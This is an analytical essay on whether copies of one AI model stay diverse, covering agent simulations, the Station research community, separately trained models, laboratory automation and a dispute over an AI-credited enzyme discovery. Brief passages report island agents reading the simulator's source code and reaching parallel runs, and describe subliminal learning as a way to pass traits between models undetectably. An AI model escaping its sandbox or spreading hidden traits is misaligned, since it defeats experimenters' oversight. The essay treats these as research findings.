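The test used five tasks, one family of older models and a model as the judge. It also lacked an important control, an agent that kept the cautious description throughout and met the same users. That agent might have saved the same notes and become just as decisive, in which case the users' preferences would explain the result, not the temporary change of self-description. Either way, a copy's past can keep affecting its work after its instructions return to normal.

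It is uncertain whether such differences would last for years. On the island, the memory files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything. But an agent with a long history must eventually summarise its notes or read only some of them. Every copy will use the same weights to choose what to keep, so the copies may all discard the same unusual details.

### Research lineages in Station

Station is closer to real science than the island or the social network, because its agents try to answer research questions. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes it as a simulated scientific community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Time passes in ticks, and each agent acts once per tick.

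Several features of the design are meant to keep agents different. An agent can stay for at most 150 ticks. Its replacement can join an existing lineage and inherit the private notes of all its predecessors, or it can found a new lineage. A departing agent can write its successor's role. For its first 20 ticks, each agent can read its own lineage's records but cannot read the community's papers or talk to other agents, so it has some time to form a view before it learns what the others think.

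Du and Chung gave Station the main questions of three recent papers about neural networks, without the papers' findings or web access. They had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items beforehand, and they counted how many the agents rediscovered. Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% on average over three runs per question. Two other research systems, with at least as much time for experiments, rediscovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

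This result cannot be credited to copies of one model, because Station runs three agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Agents also receive different roles, such as analytical or creative, and a lineage always stays with one model. Each rival system used a single model at a time and had a central controller. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

The published tests isolate the effects of only some of Station's features. On a question about planning in game-playing networks, Station recovered 75.8%. When the researchers removed two features that stop agents from giving up too early, a supervising agent and regular periods of self-criticism, the figure fell to 57.9%. This was still about three times the best rival's 19.2%, so most of Station's lead on this question must have come from something else. That could be the mix of models, the internal literature,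 the early isolation or the freedom to choose a direction.

The inherited notes probably contributed little to the score. Agents can leave once they are 90 ticks old, and each successor then spends 20 ticks alone, so nearly everything the community had found by tick 100 came from the founding agents. By then Station had recovered 72.4% on the planning question, compared with 75.8% at tick 300, and the pattern was the same on the other two questions. Later generations may have done good work that was not on the list of known findings, but the test gives no evidence of it.

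An author of the original planning paper rated 24 research proposals from the agents that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they were too concerned with minor details. The agents had thus found many directions of their own, but this expert considered most of them not worth pursuing. A single expert may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, especially about their own subject.

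Some of Station's features may also make agents more alike. During periods of self-criticism, GPT-5.5 writes every agent's response, whichever model the agent normally runs on. Du and Chung chose GPT-5.5 because they had found it more rigorous. One question is which assumptions everyone in the community is relying on, but the same model answers it for every agent.

### Differences in the weights

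All the differences so far were in text or in an agent's surroundings. Developers can also put differences into the weights.

One way to give models separate data is to train each from scratch on texts from a different period. For *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues trained a series of models on text available up to successive dates, so that knowledge of later events could not distort tests on financial news. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues went further back with Ranke-4B, a family of small models whose training texts end at dates between 1913 and 1946. The earliest model's training texts contain nothing about the First World War or modern quantum mechanics.

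A model whose training text stops in 1913 could add variety because it has not learned which ideas scientists later gave up, so it might pursue one that a modern model would dismiss. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model with a cut-off of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than goes into a leading model today, and a model trained on so little might be too weak to succeed, whatever its outlook.

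These models share no weights, so they are not copies of one another. They are more like scientists who went to different schools. Two models with close dates may still have been trained on mostly the same books, and a single reprint with a modern introduction can expose a model to knowledge from after its date.

The other way is to start from one model and train its copies further on separate data. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues did this with data that the copies produced themselves. Several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Each copy then trains on its own contributions that agree with the vote, and the process repeats. A single model trained on its own output soon stops improving, but Subramaniam and colleagues report that the group improved for more rounds and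 kept a wider range of ways to reason.

This is direct evidence that separate training can keep copies of one model different from each other, and that the variety was somewhat useful. But the vote limits which differences can survive. If only one copy finds the right answer, that answer does not count as correct and the copy is not trained on it. The method preserves different ways of reaching an answer that most copies agree on, so it suits mathematics problems better than a young field in which the majority may be wrong.

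When agents exchange notes, differences in their weights survive, but differences in their memories may not. Averaging the weights, as Hinton describes, would remove the differences in weights, and further training may also reduce them. One way this could happen is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Du and Chung gave this effect to Station's agents as a research topic. For example, a model that is fond of cats can write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists becomes fonder of cats. The effect depends on both models having started from the same base model, so copies of one model are exposed to it. If specialised copies trained on one another's results, they might come to share habits that no one could detect by reading those results.

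### What isolation costs

Keeping copies apart wastes effort when they all make the same discovery. Twelve of the thirteen island agents worked out how to get onto a platform, and one would have been enough if they had been able to talk. If n isolated agents each make a certain discovery with probability p, the expected number of unnecessary repeats is

np − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For the platform trick, with p at about 12/13 and n at 13, the expected number of repeat discoveries is about 11. For a difficult discovery that each agent has a 5% chance of making (an invented figure), it is about 0.16, and the chance that at least one agent makes the discovery is 49%. Isolated agents therefore mostly duplicate easy work. An operator could reduce this duplication by teaching all the copies the basic techniques before separating them.

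The larger drawback is that agents cannot build on each other's findings or correct each other's mistakes. Any of the island agents that regularly stacked blocks by hand could have corrected agent 7. Because errors seemed specific to individual agents, Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share discoveries and beliefs. They have not tested this, and sharing could also spread errors. If the other agents had read agent 7's note early enough, they might never have tried to place a block.

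Copies could instead share only a list of what they have already tried. Agent 12 used such a list to avoid drawing the same picture twice, and a shared one could help thirteen agents avoid repeating one another's work. OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, which was tested against Station, worked roughly like this. Du and Chung told its lead agent to keep a register of approaches, to let the other agents begin without knowing the favoured hypothesis, and to redirect any that were converging. Codex recovered only 15.4% of the findings, but it also differed from Station in many other ways, so the result shows only that a register and instructions to stay diverse were not enough.

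Experimenters also have to enforce isolation. Before Cloos and colleagues put each island agent in its own closed environment, some agents read the simulator's source code, and others found parallel runs and began to interact with them.

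## Trials of AI in physical laboratory work

The island agents could write down most of what they learned because the simulator gave them the exact position of every block. Laboratory workers judge many things by sight and touch, and a single mistake can set them back months. Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed twelve people who do such work for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), in their workplaces where possible. They included neuroscientists, nuclear fusion researchers, a cell biologist and a man who studies primates in rainforests. Most of the twelve used AI mainly at a desk, to write code or plan experiments.

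### Why twelve scientists leave AI at the desk

The reason they mentioned most often was the consequences of a mistake. One neuroscientist's group spends about six months training its rats and three months building the devices that record their brain activity. Surgery to implant a device usually takes about eight hours, and if it goes wrong the rat may die. A fusion researcher said a team may have only ten chances to take a measurement and can't replace any that it spoils.

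Many of them also work in places where AI is hard to use. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to prevent contamination. The neuroscientist keeps phones out of the experiment room because Wi-Fi may disturb his recordings. The cell biologist follows a laminated sheet that she can spray clean, because her gloves often have chemicals on them.

Others doubted that AI could match judgement they found hard to put into words. A student who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes got little help from ChatGPT because she couldn't describe how her robot was moving. The cell biologist thought AI could not plan a whole experiment for her because it lacked information about how work moves between the rooms of her laboratory.

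Some of this knowledge would be easy to give to copies of a model. The cell biologist could probably describe her rooms and their equipment in an afternoon. The feel of a fusion fuel capsule when someone handles it correctly is somatic tacit knowledge, which is harder to describe, and Hou and colleagues point out that even video would miss it. The ban on devices also means that the laboratory has no camera recordings for a model to learn from.

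Twelve interviews are enough to find common problems, but not to measure how common they are. If a fifth of all scientists faced some barrier, a random sample of twelve would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But this sample was not random. Most of the twelve were early in their careers, all worked in the United States, Britain or Switzerland, and they were probably more open to AI than their colleagues. They also demonstrated their tasks instead of being observed during real work, which was too delicate to interrupt.

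The interviews can't show whether AI would fail at these tasks. The primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart and said that software was still far behind him. Schofield's neural network had already performed well at telling other chimpanzees apart, though the researcher may be right about his own animals and footage. He had also found AI useful in the field, when he asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use on acrylic.

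### Good answers and unsuccessful experiments

Models have already learned a lot of practical laboratory knowledge from text. Götting and colleagues tested this in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), with 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them. The scores are low partly because an answer counted only if it included every correct statement and no wrong ones.

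Much of what experts learn at the bench has therefore been published or can be inferred from published work. Collins would call this knowledge relational, because it was only unstated or hard to find. Every copy of o3 has it, so it makes the copies useful advisers but does not add variety among them.

People with little training can also use models to answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet.

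In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues found much less benefit in physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with language models and the internet, or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

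The trial had too few successes to detect a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the model group. An extra 6 points would nearly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues' own pooled estimate is that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more, especially if they can watch what a novice is doing.

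A question in a test is easier than the same problem in a laboratory because the question's writer has already noticed that something is wrong, left out what doesn't matter and put the rest into words or a photograph. A novice at the bench must do all this before asking for help. Like the people who built TEA lasers from a circuit diagram, the novice may not know that the length of a lead is worth mentioning.

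Mistakes also accumulate over a long procedure. Someone with a 90% chance of doing each of 20 steps correctly has only about a 12% chance of completing them all, if the mistakes are independent and can't be repaired. Advice that eliminated mistakes on one step would raise this only to about 14%. To make a large difference, an adviser would have to improve most of the steps, including those where the novice knows what to do but does it clumsily.

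### Turning skill into recordings

Several scientists interviewed by Hou and colleagues wanted AI to keep records. One fusion researcher said there was "a lot of tribal knowledge" in his field, and some laboratories had shelves of binders that people seldom read. The cell biologist imagined a system that would record a mistake she made at one step and warn the next person to reach it. Such a system would turn part of a laboratory's tradition into data while that tradition was still in use. But another laboratory could load the same warnings in minutes, which would remove one difference between the two.

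Smart glasses can already record what a scientist sees. In *LabOS*, Cong and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200 videos of laboratory work and found that leading models often couldn't tell what the person had done. After further training on such material, their own model detected errors with over 90% accuracy. Any copy of that model has the same skill. The figure doesn't measure how well the model would work in a laboratory with other habits, where a step that looks like a mistake may be deliberate.

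Video suits skills whose important parts are visible, such as the order of steps or the angle of a tool. It is less useful for details like the grease on the Glasgow physicists' thread. A glove with pressure sensors could record some of what a hand feels. A robot could use the recording only if its fingers sensed pressure in a similar way, so the skill might transfer easily between identical robots but poorly between different ones.

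People also behave differently when they know a camera is recording them. A technician who usually skips a step may perform it for the video. The model would then learn the official protocol, which it could have read anyway, and miss the habit that made this laboratory different from others.

### Machines that log every run

A robotic laboratory can record every experiment, including the failures. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to one of Ginkgo's automated laboratories to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 chose the ingredients and read the results of more than 36,000 reactions, and it cut the cost by 40%. People still prepared the chemicals and loaded the machines.

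Copies of GPT-5 could share these recipes at once, since a recipe is a list of ingredients and amounts. However, the companies reported that some of the recipes were particularly suited to conditions common in automated laboratories. A recipe's usefulness therefore depends partly on the equipment, and another laboratory might need a different recipe.

An earlier project by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, suggests how much results can depend on the machine. In December 2025 the companies reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient when people did the work by hand. When a robot carried out part of the procedure, it reproduced the relative improvements fairly well, but it lacked some of the people's manual skill, and its absolute yields were only about a tenth of theirs.

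Robots can also help diagnose problems in their own laboratory. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues at MIT, 2025) describes CRESt, a robotic system used to look for a cheaper material for fuel cells. Over three months, CRESt tried more than 900 mixtures of elements and ran about 3,500 tests. The best mixture gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

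The experiments were hard to repeat at first, so the team had models monitor them through cameras and suggest causes. The models could detect a sample that was a millimetre out of shape or an object that a pipette had moved. Some of this knowledge, such as the effect of a misshapen sample, would be useful in any similar laboratory, but a note that one particular pipette tends to knock things over would not help a copy working elsewhere.

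Other robots learn manual skills by practising. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Luo and colleagues let a robot arm try tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer, while a person occasionally corrected it. After one to two and a half hours of practice per task, the arm succeeded almost every time. It was faster than robots that had only learned to imitate people, and succeeded about twice as often.

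This practice gives a machine something like somatic tacit knowledge. The arm's skill is stored in the weights of its control program, which nobody can read as instructions. Yet an operator can copy the file onto a thousand identical arms, which is impossible with a technician's manual skill. In people, skills that are hard to put into words are also hard to copy. A robot's tacit skill can be copied without anyone explaining it, so it can stop being a source of variety.

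The skill may still depend on the arm's motors, the shape of its gripper and the position of its cameras. Moving it to a different robot would probably take further practice, though perhaps less than starting again. Many laboratory tasks also happen too rarely for a robot to practise them. A neuroengineer in Hou and colleagues' study decided to have people place fragile clumps of living cells under a microscope, because he thought it was not worth training a machine for tasks that someone might perform only once.

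### Would automated laboratories grow apart?

Suppose two automated laboratories work on the same chemical problem. One has a slow mixer, and the other can't keep its temperature steady. The agents in the first will discover recipes that need little mixing, while those in the second will discover recipes that tolerate changes in temperature. After a year, a new agent in either laboratory reads the log of past runs and begins with whatever has worked there. It learns its predecessors' preferences but may not learn that faulty equipment caused them.

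This comes close to a laboratory tradition, and it could also influence which questions the agents study later. Agents with many recipes that need little mixing may choose to study materials those recipes can make, and never try materials that need vigorous stirring. The difference could then last after someone replaces the mixer.

An operator could test whether such a habit is more than an adjustment to the equipment by moving agents, along with their notes, from one laboratory to the other. If the agents changed their methods after a few runs, they had only been adapting to the old mixer, but if they kept avoiding vigorous stirring although the new mixer worked well, they had brought a tradition with them.

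Central planning would work against these traditions. *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters* (Strieth-Kalthoff et al., 2024) describes a centrally planned project in which five laboratories on three continents searched for laser materials. A shared system used all their results to propose the next experiments. The laboratories found 21 materials that were among the best-performing known. They had different equipment, but the shared plan gave them little opportunity to develop different ideas of what was worth trying.

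Managers may also want laboratories to be alike so that AI advice works in all of them. Uniform advice works only when problems split into nearly separate parts, and Fazelpour and colleagues point out that organisations often create this separation through standard protocols and a division of labour. These standards would also remove many local differences, and strict standardisation can make the local truth the same in every laboratory.

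An automated laboratory can also keep repeating a mistaken practice. In 2023, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of them was new. They argued that the software had often mistaken known materials, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for new ones in which every atom has a fixed place. More runs could not have corrected this, because the same software would have analyzed all the results. A second laboratory that identified crystals differently might have noticed the error within days.

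### An enzyme system with two accounts of its discovery

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's contribution from the local work of scientists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from a biology group the company had formed that spring. The system, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a neighbouring gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

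According to Anthropic, its scientists gave Claude only high-level direction, asking it to search a huge database for unusual enzymes of this type. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 agents worked for some 21 hours, identifying more than 200,000 such enzymes and narrowing them to about 3,500, then to 20. One agent noticed the repeats, counted them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work.

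Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, gives a different account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. His group used data from the same 2022 experiment that, in Anthropic's account, the AI had found by itself. He had also worked with Claude for three years and given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

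Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks his material may have reached the model through training, or the search may have relied more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second more plausible.

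Anthropic replied it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished work. Two groups often reach the same result independently, so the similarity alone doesn't show that anything leaked.

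Earlier human research on this kind of enzyme contributed to the result even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in one giant virus and a stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known, but claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the neighbouring gene as parts of one system.

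People also chose what to search for and tested what the agents found. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Its lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. That kind of training helps people see why a row of repeats next to an enzyme might matter.

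Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, trace an agent's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. All 950 agents were copies of that model and had the same signals, so another copy might well have noticed the repeats if it had read the same sequence. The agents probably differed mainly in which DNA they examined. That difference is enough to find a rare pattern that the model can already recognise. If the model had no signal for some other oddity, all 950 agents could have missed it.

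Yoon and colleagues also report that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly. Transcripts are good evidence of what an agent did during the search, but they can't show what its training had prepared it to notice. Anthropic could repeat the search with an older model whose training ended before Mestre shared the relevant drafts. If that model also found the repeats, the drafts were not necessary for finding them. A failure would be only weak evidence that the drafts were needed, because the older model might be less capable.

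Mestre is now ending his projects with Claude and moving to other AI models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving such tools their unpublished results. If they hesitate, AI agents will have less access to the knowledge held in individual laboratories, and it will stay there for longer.
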